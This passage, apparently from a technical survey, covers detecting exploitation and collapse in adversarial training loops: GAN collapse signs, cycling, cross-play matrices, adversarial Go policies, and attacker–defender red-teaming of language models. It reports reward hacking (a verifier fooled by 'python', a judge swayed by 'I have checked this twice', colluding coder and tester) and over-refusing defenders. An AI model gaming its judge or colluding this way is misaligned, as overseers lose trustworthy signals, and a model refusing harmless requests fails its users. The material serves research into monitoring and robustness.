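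A penalty on the discriminator's gradients prevented collapse, but at its standard strength it cut the Inception Score by 45%. Brock and colleagues concluded that it was better to let the models collapse and use a version saved beforehand.

They also went back to saved versions from before a collapse, in most cases 10,000 or 20,000 iterations earlier, and resumed training with one thing changed:

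| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the learning rate of either role or both | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the discriminator's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's learning rate | Later collapse, sometimes by over 100,000 iterations, but no further improvement |
| Freeze the generator | The discriminator stays stable and its loss slowly falls |
| Freeze the discriminator | The generator collapses at once, and the discriminator's loss passes 300 (normally 0 to 3) |

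Doubling the learning rates caused collapse, even though a new model can normally train at those rates. The models had therefore become fragile thousands of iterations before their images got worse. Engineers could try to use this as a warning by doubling the learning rates on a copy of the model and seeing if it collapses. But all the saved versions came from runs that later collapsed, so the experiment doesn't show how often a healthy model would fail the same test.

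The last row is a clear case of exploitation. Once the discriminator stopped learning, the generator increased its own reward while its images deteriorated, much as the student did against a frozen discriminator in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. The discriminators had also memorised the training set, which gave the generators an obvious weakness to exploit. They classified over 98% of training images correctly, but only 50% to 55% of unseen real images, about the same as guessing. Memorisation, too, occurred in models that had not collapsed, so it can't be used as a warning sign.

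### Signs in the generator's output, the discriminator's weights and the loss surface

In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly the generator's output responds to small changes in the input noise in different directions. The condition number is the square of the ratio between the strongest and weakest responses. When it is very high, changing the noise in some directions has almost no effect on the image.

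Researchers trained ten GANs on handwritten digits, identical except for their random starting weights. The condition number rose sharply in all ten, then stayed high or kept climbing in about half the runs and came down in the others. The four runs with the lowest condition numbers also had the four best scores. For each model, the researchers counted how many of 360 samples showed the digit it produced least often. The correlation between that count and the logarithm of the condition number was −0.86, so models with higher condition numbers tended to leave digits out.

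Of the early indicators, the condition number comes closest to a forecast because it separates good runs from bad ones. However, one run moved from the bad group to the good group during training, and its scores improved along with its condition number.

Constraining the condition number helped, unlike constraining BigGAN's singular values. Odena and colleagues added a penalty whenever the generator's response to a small change in the noise was too strong or too weak. With this penalty, nine out of ten runs on CIFAR-10 ended up in the good group. In the tenth, the penalty failed to lower the condition number. A more recent paper, *Evolution of Discriminator and Generator Gradients in GAN Training*, uses a similar measure of the generator's sensitivity in describing training as a phase of fitting followed by a phase of collapse.

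Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs*, examined the discriminator's weights in 26 training set-ups. Many singular values dropped sharply in all ten set-ups that suffered mode collapse, and in none of the other 16. The drop was therefore a reliable sign of collapse, but it gave no measurable lead time in the set-up they describe in most detail. There, the scores and the singular values were fine at iteration 19,000, began to fall at 20,000 and had dropped steeply by 21,000. Raising the falling singular values prevented mode collapse, so Liu and colleagues regard the drop as a cause and not only a symptom.

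Durall and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss using the eigenvalues of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). A large eigenvalue means the loss curves steeply in some direction. On four datasets of small images, the largest eigenvalues fell while the Inception Score rose. After about 25 epochs (passes through the data), the eigenvalues started to rise, and mode collapse began at about the same time. Removing the steepest directions from each update prevented the collapse and raised the average Inception Score on handwritten digits from 4.30 to 7.14.

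*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) adds some simpler indicators, including a smoother generator loss as a sign of stability. The ring experiment by Sidheekh and colleagues is a reason for caution, since loss curves can also settle when a generator produces only a few clusters.

### Why singular values rise in one account and fall in another

Brock and colleagues saw singular values rise at collapse, while Liu and colleagues saw them fall. Part of the difference comes from how they plotted the values. Brock and colleagues plotted the three largest values unscaled, while Liu and colleagues plotted all the values after dividing them by the largest. If a matrix has singular values of 2, 1.8 and 1.6, and only the largest changes, growing to 10, the first kind of plot shows a rise from 2 to 10. The second kind shows the other two values falling from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.18 and 0.16.

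The signs of collapse also differ between the generator and the discriminator. In *PE-GAN*, Hashemi, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) trained GANs to imitate images from a particle detector. No standard image score suited these images, so they relied on visual checks and the singular values used in BigGAN. At collapse, the largest values exploded in the generator and suddenly dropped in the discriminator. In BigGAN, however, the discriminator's values had jumped upward, so the direction of change isn't consistent even within one role.

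A monitor can also miss a collapse if it tracks the wrong part of the model. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a GAN trained on classes of very unequal size, in which mode collapse affected particular classes. FID suddenly got worse while the discriminator's largest singular values stayed normal. The singular values that exploded were in the part of the generator that adjusts its output for each class.

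Weights are also connected to mode collapse outside adversarial training. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) studies a type of generator that has no discriminator and traces mode collapse to solutions whose weight matrices act mainly in a few directions. Changes in the singular values can therefore accompany a loss of variety even when there is no other role to exploit.

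### What carries over to other loops

The brief training test behind the duality gap should work in any loop where engineers can freeze one role and train a copy of the other. In a loop with an answerer and a judge, for example, they could train a copy of the answerer for 50 steps against the frozen judge. If the copy's reward rose from 0.70 to 0.95, a small audit of its answers would show whether they had also become more accurate. If they had not, the judge has a flaw that the main model may soon find too. The warning comes early because the copy has trained further than the main model.

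The test takes a lot of compute for language models, and a full-length one could take more than the training it is meant to protect. Researchers trained the GAN copies for 150 to 2,000 steps, while the student in Ye and colleagues' experiments began hacking its frozen discriminator after only about 300.

The guarantee behind the duality gap does not carry over to other multi-role loops. The gap detects that a generator fails to produce dogs only because the payoff includes real images of dogs. In adversarial distillation, the teacher's answers are a partial substitute for real data, since they can reveal that the student differs from the teacher but not that the teacher is wrong. A loop with no outside data has no substitute. When the coder and tester in the earlier example collude, both already receive the maximum reward and neither can gain by changing, so the gap is zero even though none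 of the code works.

An alarm threshold for the gap doesn't transfer from one training setup to another, even between GANs. The unstable spiral run, which had lost 19 of its 20 clusters, had a gap of 1.22, while an ordinary GAN on CIFAR-10 had a larger gap of 2.36, although its FID of 28.65 was not far behind the best model's 22.25. The gap also depends on how long the copies train. For one bad model, Grnarova and colleagues measured a gap of 10.0 after 500 steps and 12.3 after 2,000, but the ranking of the models they compared stayed the same.

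Weight measurements are easier to transfer, since they need only the weights or a batch of ordinary inputs. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests them on language models trained to predict text. It confirms that the largest singular value is an ambiguous signal, because it also grows during healthy learning and varies widely between models and layers. The paper proposes looking instead at how a layer's inputs line up with the direction that the layer stretches most. In a healthy layer, some inputs point along that direction and others against it, but before a failure nearly all of them point the same way.

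In one run, this change was visible by about step 6,600, roughly 4,400 steps before the loss exploded around step 11,000. Abnormal growth in the largest singular value became apparent around step 8,000, roughly 3,000 steps before the explosion. But Qiu and colleagues used that abnormal growth to choose which layer to examine, so an engineer watching every layer live might not get as much warning. *SIGMA* (2026) proposes another check for language models, which tracks whether their internal representations are becoming concentrated in fewer directions.

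Both methods look for a model that is breaking down. A model that exploits its judge may still train smoothly, with stable weights and varied answers, and neither paper tests that case.

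## Does cycling mean that one role is exploiting another?

Cycling alone doesn't show that one role is exploiting another. Training cycles when the roles keep returning to strategies they have used before, often making their rewards rise and fall in turn. Cycling can happen even when no role has a flaw, and exploitation can happen without cycling. For example, the reward of the answerer that learned to add "I have checked this twice" climbed steadily. A cycle is suspicious when a role becomes vulnerable again to something it had learned to resist. Ordinary reward curves can't show this because they record only contests between current versions, so engineers have to test against saved versions.

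### Cycling without a flaw

In one of the simplest games that cycle, one player controls a number $x$, the other controls $y$, and the payoff is $xy$. The first player tries to minimize the payoff and the second tries to maximize it. At the equilibrium, $x = y = 0$, neither player can gain by changing its number. The payoff is the entire task, so no reward can come from a judge's mistake.

Suppose both numbers start out positive. The first player gains by lowering $x$ until it is negative. The second then gains by lowering $y$, and once $y$ is negative, the first gains by raising $x$ again. Each player responds sensibly to the other, and they keep cycling.

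If both players update at once with step size $\eta$, the new values are

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step, however small the steps are. If the players alternate, the second responds to the first one's new value:

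$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x' = \eta x + (1-\eta^2)\,y$$

This update has a determinant of 1, so it preserves areas. It also leaves $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ unchanged. For $\eta$ below 2, the points with a given value of that quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, so the players circle forever without drifting away or settling. With $\eta = 0.1$, one cycle takes about 63 steps.

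| Step | Alternating $(x, y)$ | Simultaneous $(x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 16 | (0.02, 1.00) | (−0.03, 1.08) |
| 31 | (−1.00, 0.04) | (−1.17, 0.06) |
| 47 | (−0.06, −1.00) | (−0.04, −1.26) |
| 63 | (1.00, 0.02) | (1.37, −0.01) |

In the alternating version, the second player's reward swings between about +0.5 and −0.5, peaking about every 31 steps. Someone looking at the chart could easily mistake this for two roles taking turns exploiting each other.

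*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses this game as a simple example and proves that alternating players never converge, although the average of their past positions approaches the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison to games where each player controls many numbers. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that alternating players also stay at least a minimum distance from the equilibrium.

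Longer training phases can make the swings grow. While $y$ is frozen, the first player's gradient is constant, so $k$ steps of size $\eta$ have the same effect as one step of size $k\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, phases of 20 steps or more put $k\eta$ at or above the limit of 2, and the players spiral outward even though they alternate. So if the swings grow after someone lengthens the phases, the schedule alone could be the cause.

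Developers can also suppress this kind of cycling. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) pulls each player toward the running average of its past strategies, which turns the rotation into a spiral toward the equilibrium, at least for players that start near it. But a run that has stopped cycling may still have a weakness. With a strong pull in larger games, the strategies stopped moving while their exploitability (how much the best possible opponent could win against them) stayed at around 0.1. A related method without the pull reduced exploitability to about 0.0000001 in the same games.

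### How each version can beat the last while nothing improves

Cycling can also come from the game itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. If each new version trains only against the previous one, it beats its predecessor every time, but version 4 is the same as version 1. Games like this are called non-transitive because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

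Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a smooth version called the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent $v$ scores

$$v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

against agent $w$. A positive score is a win. For two agents on the edge of a disc of radius 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $w$, so the best reply to any agent lies a quarter turn clockwise from it. If each version is the best reply to the last, version 4 beats version 3 by the maximum margin, ties with version 2 and loses to version 1 by the maximum margin. Version 5 is back at the start. Every version's average score against the whole disc is zero, so none of them is better than the others overall.

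The agent at the centre ties with everyone, and agents further from the centre are more exploitable. A learner that trained only against its predecessor would have no reason to stay at the centre, because it could do better against that opponent by moving to the edge.

Most games combine progress with cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game, in which both players choose from the same set of agents and one's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In chess, for example, a grandmaster beats every beginner, but among three grandmasters, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. The theorem doesn't cover GANs or an answerer and a judge, because the two roles in each pair have different jobs.

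Loops with different roles can still cycle. For example, an attacker might hide harmful requests inside stories until the defender learns to refuse them, then switch to foreign languages. If the defender learns to refuse those too but forgets about stories, the attacker can go back to them. The attacker's reward recovers each time without any new skill. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that such cycling can make progress difficult to measure.

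### What win rates and Elo ratings hide

A win rate against the latest opponent can't distinguish progress from rock-paper-scissors cycling, since the newest version beats its predecessor in both cases. Elo ratings, which chess players use, can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers, so that a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of games.

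Suppose that each version in a rock-paper-scissors cycle beats the last one 76% of the time, and engineers compute ratings only from games between consecutive versions. The rating rises by 200 points per version, so version 10 stands 1,800 points above version 1, although both play the same strategy. If the engineers include games between all the versions, the three strategies get equal ratings. Those ratings are fair as averages, but they don't show that each strategy loses to one of the others 76% of the time.

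*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) showed that Elo can also rank players wrongly when there is no cycle. For example, if player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%, only player 1 has a winning record against both opponents, but player 2 wins more games in total and gets the higher rating. In a training loop, a version that almost always beats weak opponents could get a higher rating than one that beats every opponent slightly more than half the time.

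Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, found this kind of disagreement among agents trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens. In a tournament of 50 agents, the one with the most wins was only eighth by number of opponents beaten. Among the top 20, 15% of all groups of three beat each other in a circle. (Coin flips would give 25%, so in a game with this much luck, some of the circles may be noise.)

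The choice of opponents matters as much as the counting method. Agents that had trained partly against fixed outside opponents were the hardest for outsiders, including two language models, to beat. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, their average finish was 17.7th.

### How to build and read a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix is a table of results of every saved version of one role against every saved version of another. Engineers can build one as follows:

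1. Save both roles at regular intervals.
2. Run each saved attacker against each saved defender on the same tasks.
3. Enter the attacker's success rate in the cell for that pair.

The two matrices below use invented numbers. Rows are attackers, columns are defenders, and each cell is the percentage of attacks that succeed. In the first matrix, both roles improve.

| Progress | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Average |
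|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 50 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 19.5 |
| **A2** | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6 | 39 |
| **A3** | 94 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 61 |
| **A4** | 98 | 94 | 80 | 50 | 80.5 |

In the second, they go round in a circle, in the same pattern as the disc game.

| Cycling | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| **A2** | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| **A3** | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
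| **A4** | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

The cells on the diagonal and next to it are identical in both runs. These are the contests between current versions and their immediate predecessors, so an engineer who logged only those would see the same curve in both. The runs differ in the far corners. The oldest attacker gets past the newest defender 2% of the time under progress and 80% of the time under cycling, so under cycling a weakness has returned.

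*FORK* (2026) reports a matrix of this kind for language models. One model attacks an AI assistant, while another, the guardrail, approves or blocks the assistant's actions. Both improve by revising libraries of written advice, so no weights change. Each attacker update raised the attack success rate against the current guardrail by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. However, the success rate averaged over all attackers fell from 51.0% to 32.7% over the first two guardrail updates and then stopped falling.

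No attacker version was the best against every guardrail. Attacker A3 succeeded on 31.2% of tasks against guardrail D4 but on at least 39.1% against the later D6, which is consistent with a weakness returning. The matrix covers only 65 tasks from a single run, so the difference is about five tasks and may be due to chance. The developers used the matrix to choose which guardrail to deploy, and they picked D4 over the last one, D8. In *GPT-Red* (2026), by contrast, later attackers did better against nearly all saved defenders.

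Filling in a matrix takes a lot of compute for long runs, since 50 saved versions of each role make 2,500 pairings. The matrix can also miss a cycle that training hasn't completed. For example, if the saved versions include only rock and paper, paper looks like steady progress.

The matrix has a more serious limit in loops without true labels, where each cell shows only how often a judge accepts an answerer's answers. If later answerers score higher with every saved judge, they may have become more accurate, or they may have become better at persuading those judges.

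### Ancestors, leagues and exploiters

Playing the current version of one role against earlier versions of its opponent takes less computation, because it needs only one row or column of the matrix. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed such comparisons for simulated evolution in 1995, in *Tracking the Red Queen*.

Developers have since included a program's past versions among its training opponents. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, found cycling under several types of self-play in a simple game. They also note that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions.

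In fictitious self-play, the learner meets all its past versions equally often, which wastes many games on weak opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a refinement, prioritised fictitious self-play, in which learner $A$ meets past opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where $C$ runs over all the saved opponents and $f$ sets the priorities. If $f(p) = 1-p$, an ancestor that the learner beats 20% of the time gets four times as many games as one that it beats 80% of the time. These probabilities are useful to log. If an old opponent that had nearly dropped out of the schedule starts to come back, the learner has forgotten how to beat it.

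AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of past and current players. Bertrand and colleagues recount that its developers described plain self-play as "more forgetful" and used the league to avoid cycles. The league also contained exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in particular players. An exploiter doesn't have to play well against anyone else, so its win rate against its target directly estimates how exploitable that target is.

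Training against a longer history of opponents reduces cycling, but cycling doesn't always prevent progress. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each round produces a program meant to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The number of rock-paper-scissors trios fell by 77% when the history was extended from one past champion to the full ten rounds. But average results against 317 human-written programs not used in training improved over the rounds at every history length, including the shortest. An alarm that counted cycles would therefore have gone off more often in the one-champion runs than in the full-history runs, even though held-out performance was rising in both.

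### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Neither a matrix nor a league can reveal a weakness that no saved opponent exploits. To look for one, researchers freeze a player and train a new opponent against it, as they do when estimating the duality gap. The new opponent's results give a lower bound on the player's exploitability, because a better opponent might win even more.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing itself. The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. In an even contest, perfect play by both sides would give each a 50% win rate, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points.

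The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, and the name is unrelated to cycling in training. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. A human expert learned the attack and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

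KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all three. "Visits" in the table measure how much a program searches before each move.

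| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
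| A new Go program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The nine rounds of attack and defence also produced a real cross-play matrix, which looks like the progress example. Given enough search, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers generally did well against earlier defenders. The final defender would have seemed robust if tested only against its past opponents, but the new attacker beat it with another variant of the ring attack, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

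An attacker's failure is weak evidence too. Three of the attackers in the nine rounds did badly against the defenders they had trained against. The final attacker beat the same defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

### Which cycles are suspicious

High exploitability means that a role has a weakness, but its training partner may not be exploiting it. For example, KataGo's self-play partner had the same blind spot as KataGo and never exploited it. Engineers can check whether one role is exploiting another's weakness during training by holding one role fixed and watching the other.

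Suppose defender version 4 blocks 88% of the attacks by attacker version 3, while defender version 8 blocks 90% of current attacks but only 55% of attacker version 3's. The old attacker hasn't changed since it was saved, so the defender must have got worse against it. The current attacker can now raise its reward by going back to old attacks, which is exploitation because it takes no new skill. A cycle is therefore suspicious when old weaknesses return and results against earlier opponents stay flat or fall.

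If results against ancestors keep rising, the oscillation alone is little reason for concern. The Go results show that a serious weakness may still remain, so it is also worth training a new opponent from time to time.

Engineers can make the same comparison for a judge by keeping a fixed set of old answers and having each new version of the judge score them again. If the judge starts to accept answers that it used to reject, engineers can't tell from the scores alone whether it has become more lenient or has corrected earlier mistakes. They could find out by auditing those answers, and because the set is fixed, they need to audit it only once.

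How early these tests give a warning depends on how often they run. If engineers test against ancestors every 500 steps, a weakness can return and go unnoticed for up to 500 steps, even if the test detects it perfectly.

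## What does a sudden drop in reward at a role switch show?

A sudden drop shows that the partner has changed in a way that lowers the role's reward. It doesn't show whether the partner has fixed a real weakness or only become stricter. Some drop is normal, because the partner has just spent a phase learning to deal with this role. Seeing no drop can be worse, since it may mean that both roles gain reward from the same flaw.

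### How to measure the drop

Suppose attacker $A$ finishes a training phase against defender $D_{\text{old}}$. The attacker is then frozen while the defender trains against it and becomes $D_{\text{new}}$. The switch drop is the attacker's reward against the old defender minus its reward against the new one, on the same tasks:

$$\text{drop} = R(A, D_{\text{old}}) - R(A, D_{\text{new}})$$

If the attacker succeeds on 60% of tasks against the old defender and 35% against the new one, the drop is 25 points. If another phase of training brings it back to 55%, it has recovered 20 of those points. All three success rates are cells of the cross-play matrix, so engineers who already build one don't need extra runs. An ordinary reward chart gives only a rough estimate of the drop, because the batches before and after the switch contain different tasks.

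In a zero-sum loop, the drop gives no information beyond what is already in the partner's own reward curve. In the loop that Wen and colleagues built, for example, the frozen attacker loses whatever the defender gains during its phase. The drop is more informative when the two rewards don't mirror each other, as with an answerer and a judge.

Engineers will overstate the drop if they test only attacks that worked before. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) collected attacks that had fooled a model and trained the model to refuse them. After the first stage, the model refused 48% of them, up from 0%. But the starting figure was 0% because the researchers had picked attacks that worked, and the model was tested on the same attacks it was trained on. If every attack succeeds half the time, the ones that succeeded once will fail half the time on a second try, even if the model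 hasn't changed.

Mixing results from before and after a role switch makes a drop in reward harder to see. The attack generator in *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps running success counts for each type of attack while the defender changes. That is reasonable for guiding a search, but an attack that worked eight times out of ten against the old defender and failed all ten times against the new one would still show a success rate of 40%.

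### Four patterns and what could explain them

| Pattern | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop, recovery, better held-out results | Both roles are improving | The held-out tests miss the weakness that the role now uses |
| Drop, recovery, worse content | The partner is harder to beat, so mostly weak outputs get through | The role has found a flaw in how the reward counts success |
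| Drop, no recovery | The partner has fixed its flaw for good | The partner rejects nearly everything, or the role has lost its learning signal |
| No drop | The partner had nothing left to learn | Both roles profit from the same flaw, or the partner has stopped learning |

Of these patterns, only a missing drop is visible at the switch itself. The reward takes at least part of another phase to recover, and judging content or held-out results requires a check other than the reward. This limits how early the patterns can be used to detect exploitation.

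The same drop can also have opposite causes. Suppose an old judge accepted 800 of an answerer's 1,000 saved answers and the retrained judge accepts 600. If the 200 newly rejected answers are wrong, the judge has closed a loophole, but if they are right, it has started to reject correct answers. The answerer's reward falls by 0.20 in both cases. Auditing 50 of those 200 answers would usually show which happened.

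### When the reward recovers

The best-documented examples of healthy drops in reward come from OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, in which an attacker tries to make defender models break their instructions. The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly over a long run. The researchers matched these dips to moments when the defender had patched one strategy and the attacker had not yet found another, and they describe the dynamics as healthy.

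The held-out tests support that reading. The defender's robustness on them rose fairly steadily, and it rose faster and further than in runs with a frozen attacker. Later attackers also did better against nearly every saved defender, so they weren't just reusing earlier attacks.

However, OpenAI updated both roles in every iteration, so each dip is the net effect of both roles learning, not strictly a drop at a role switch. If the defender's learning cuts attack success by 20 points while the attacker's learning adds 15, the chart shows a dip of 5.

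Even when an attacker's reward recovers, its skill may be narrow. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others. Testing a recovered attacker against defenders it hasn't trained against would show whether it has gained general skill or only learned to exploit one defender's weakness.

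In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used true phase switches, training each role for ten steps at a time. The attacker had trained beforehand, so it began with high rewards while the defender performed poorly. The defender then improved, the attacker's reward fell, and both reward curves fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps. Attack success on the held-out HarmBench test fell from 18.8% for the original defender to 4.7% for the one trained against the larger attacker. The fluctuations therefore accompanied real progress, although the paper doesn't report the drop at each switch.

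Over three rounds of attack and defence in the experiments by Markasserithodi and colleagues, the attacks improved by one measure and got worse by another. "Answered" in the table is the share of attacks that the defender didn't refuse. The attack score also includes how specific and convincing the harmful answers were. The last column gives the same kind of score for five types of attack that the defender hadn't trained on. Lower is safer, and the original model scored 0.479.

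| Round | Answered | Convincingness (1 to 5) | Attack score (0 to 1) | Score on unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 4.79 | 0.47 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.83 | 0.24 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.38 | 0.22 | 0.115 |

The attacker's success rate rose by half, but the answers it obtained became much less convincing, and the attack score fell by more than half. The defender got safer on unfamiliar attacks in every round. An engineer who logged only refusals would see the higher success rate and think the attacker was winning.

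Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the attacker's reward measures. Markasserithodi and colleagues multiplied a quality-weighted success score by a measure of how well the answer matched the original harmful request, so empty answers received little reward. If the attacker had been rewarded for any answer at all, the same numbers would clearly have indicated reward hacking, because reward would have risen while real attacks got weaker. The figures come from the end of each round, so they show the trend but not the size of the drop at each switch.

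### When the reward doesn't recover

A lasting drop in reward can be the intended result. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early on, but further progress became steadily harder and the results stabilized. On one held-out test, the success rate of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter defender fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The defender still answered 96.8% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks, compared with 99.2% before training.

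A defender that refuses almost everything would also cause a lasting drop. Wen and colleagues trained another version of the defender without any attacker. On a different test, attacks succeeded against it 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method, but it answered only 49.6% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. Someone who looked only at attack success would have preferred this version.

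Engineers can watch for this by logging a separate reward for harmless requests, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did. That reward stayed high throughout their training. The result can depend on which requests are used, though. The defender from the first round of *CHASE* refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe questions designed to look unsafe. Its score on a general conversation test also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

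A role can also get stuck after its partner closes a loophole. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the reward model, a learned judge of answers, is retrained between rounds. The answering model tended to exploit the reward model less over the rounds, as the reward model got closer to the true preferences. But with some choices of starting point for each new round, the answering model often failed to recover from early exploitation.

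In a loop that uses GRPO, starvation may cause the drop. If a model has learned to write only answers that the old judge rewards, and the new judge rejects them all, every answer in a group gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. A rise in the share of groups with no reward spread just after a switch would support this explanation.

### When there is no drop

If the drop shrinks or disappears, the partner may have stopped improving. Results from *FORK*, where the roles revise written advice instead of weights, allow a rough estimate of the change at two switches. Attacker A3 succeeded on 37.5% of tasks against guardrail D2 and on 31.2% against its successor, D4, a drop of 6.3 points. The next attacker, A5, succeeded on 35.9% against D4 and 37.5% against D6, a rise of 1.6 points. The guardrail's average results also stopped improving after D4, which fits a partner that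 had run out of useful lessons. But with 65 tasks, 6.3 points is about four tasks and 1.6 points is about one.

The partner's own training measures may not show that it has stopped making a difference. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a defender learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Late in training, every update moved it toward the better response in all of the last 20 pairs. Yet at five of the six iterations compared, attack success was only 3 to 11 percentage points lower than in a run with a frozen defender. There was only one run of each kind, so even that gap could be due to chance.

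If a very weak attacker's success rate is already near zero, it can't fall much at a role switch. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an untrained attacker, the defender dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The defender looks successful on the chart, but defenders trained this way were less safe on average than those trained with a pretrained attacker. Attack success was 7.1% against 4.9% on HarmBench, and 32.1% against 21.8% on another test. The second comparison is uncertain because results varied widely between the three runs with an untrained attacker.

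A flaw shared by both roles can prevent the drop. When the coder and tester from the earlier example collude, retraining the tester changes nothing because its tests already earn full reward. The coder's reward stays at 1.0 before and after every switch, so the two curves look like those of a loop that has mastered its task. To expose the flaw, engineers have to check the coder against something that doesn't share it, such as independently written tests.

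### Switching to a verifier that is always right

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which the new partner really was free of the flaw. Their models solved arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could deliberately build faulty verifiers and alternate them with a correct one. They tested the alternation as a remedy, but each switch also serves as a check for exploitation.

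The faults had very different effects. These are the shares of correct answers on new problems after training, without any alternation:

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| True verifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accuracy levelled off too low with the 10% tolerance. With the "python" rule, the models learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and accuracy collapsed.

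Using the true verifier once every ten steps rescued most of the runs that had levelled off, although they learned more slowly. The collapsing runs still collapsed at that rate, only a little later, and needed the true verifier every second step.

The difference comes from how the faulty steps affected learning. Under the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepted almost everything by about step 50, so most groups had no spread in reward and the faulty steps taught the model very little. The one true step in ten could then make progress that the other nine didn't undo. Under the "python" rule, the faulty steps rewarded behaviour that conflicts with solving the problem, so nine steps pushed the model away from correct answers for every one that pushed it towards them.

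When a true verifier takes over, the drop in reward on the same answers is exactly the gap between the training reward and the true reward. Near the end of a run with the 10% tolerance, for example, reward would fall from about 1.0 to about 0.69 for the Qwen model and 0.54 for OLMo. An engineer can't tell from one such drop whether accuracy is levelling off or collapsing, because a collapsing run passes through the same values. The direction of the true reward over several probes is more useful. Each step produced 256 answers, which gives a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, so a fall of about 9 points between two probes would stand out.

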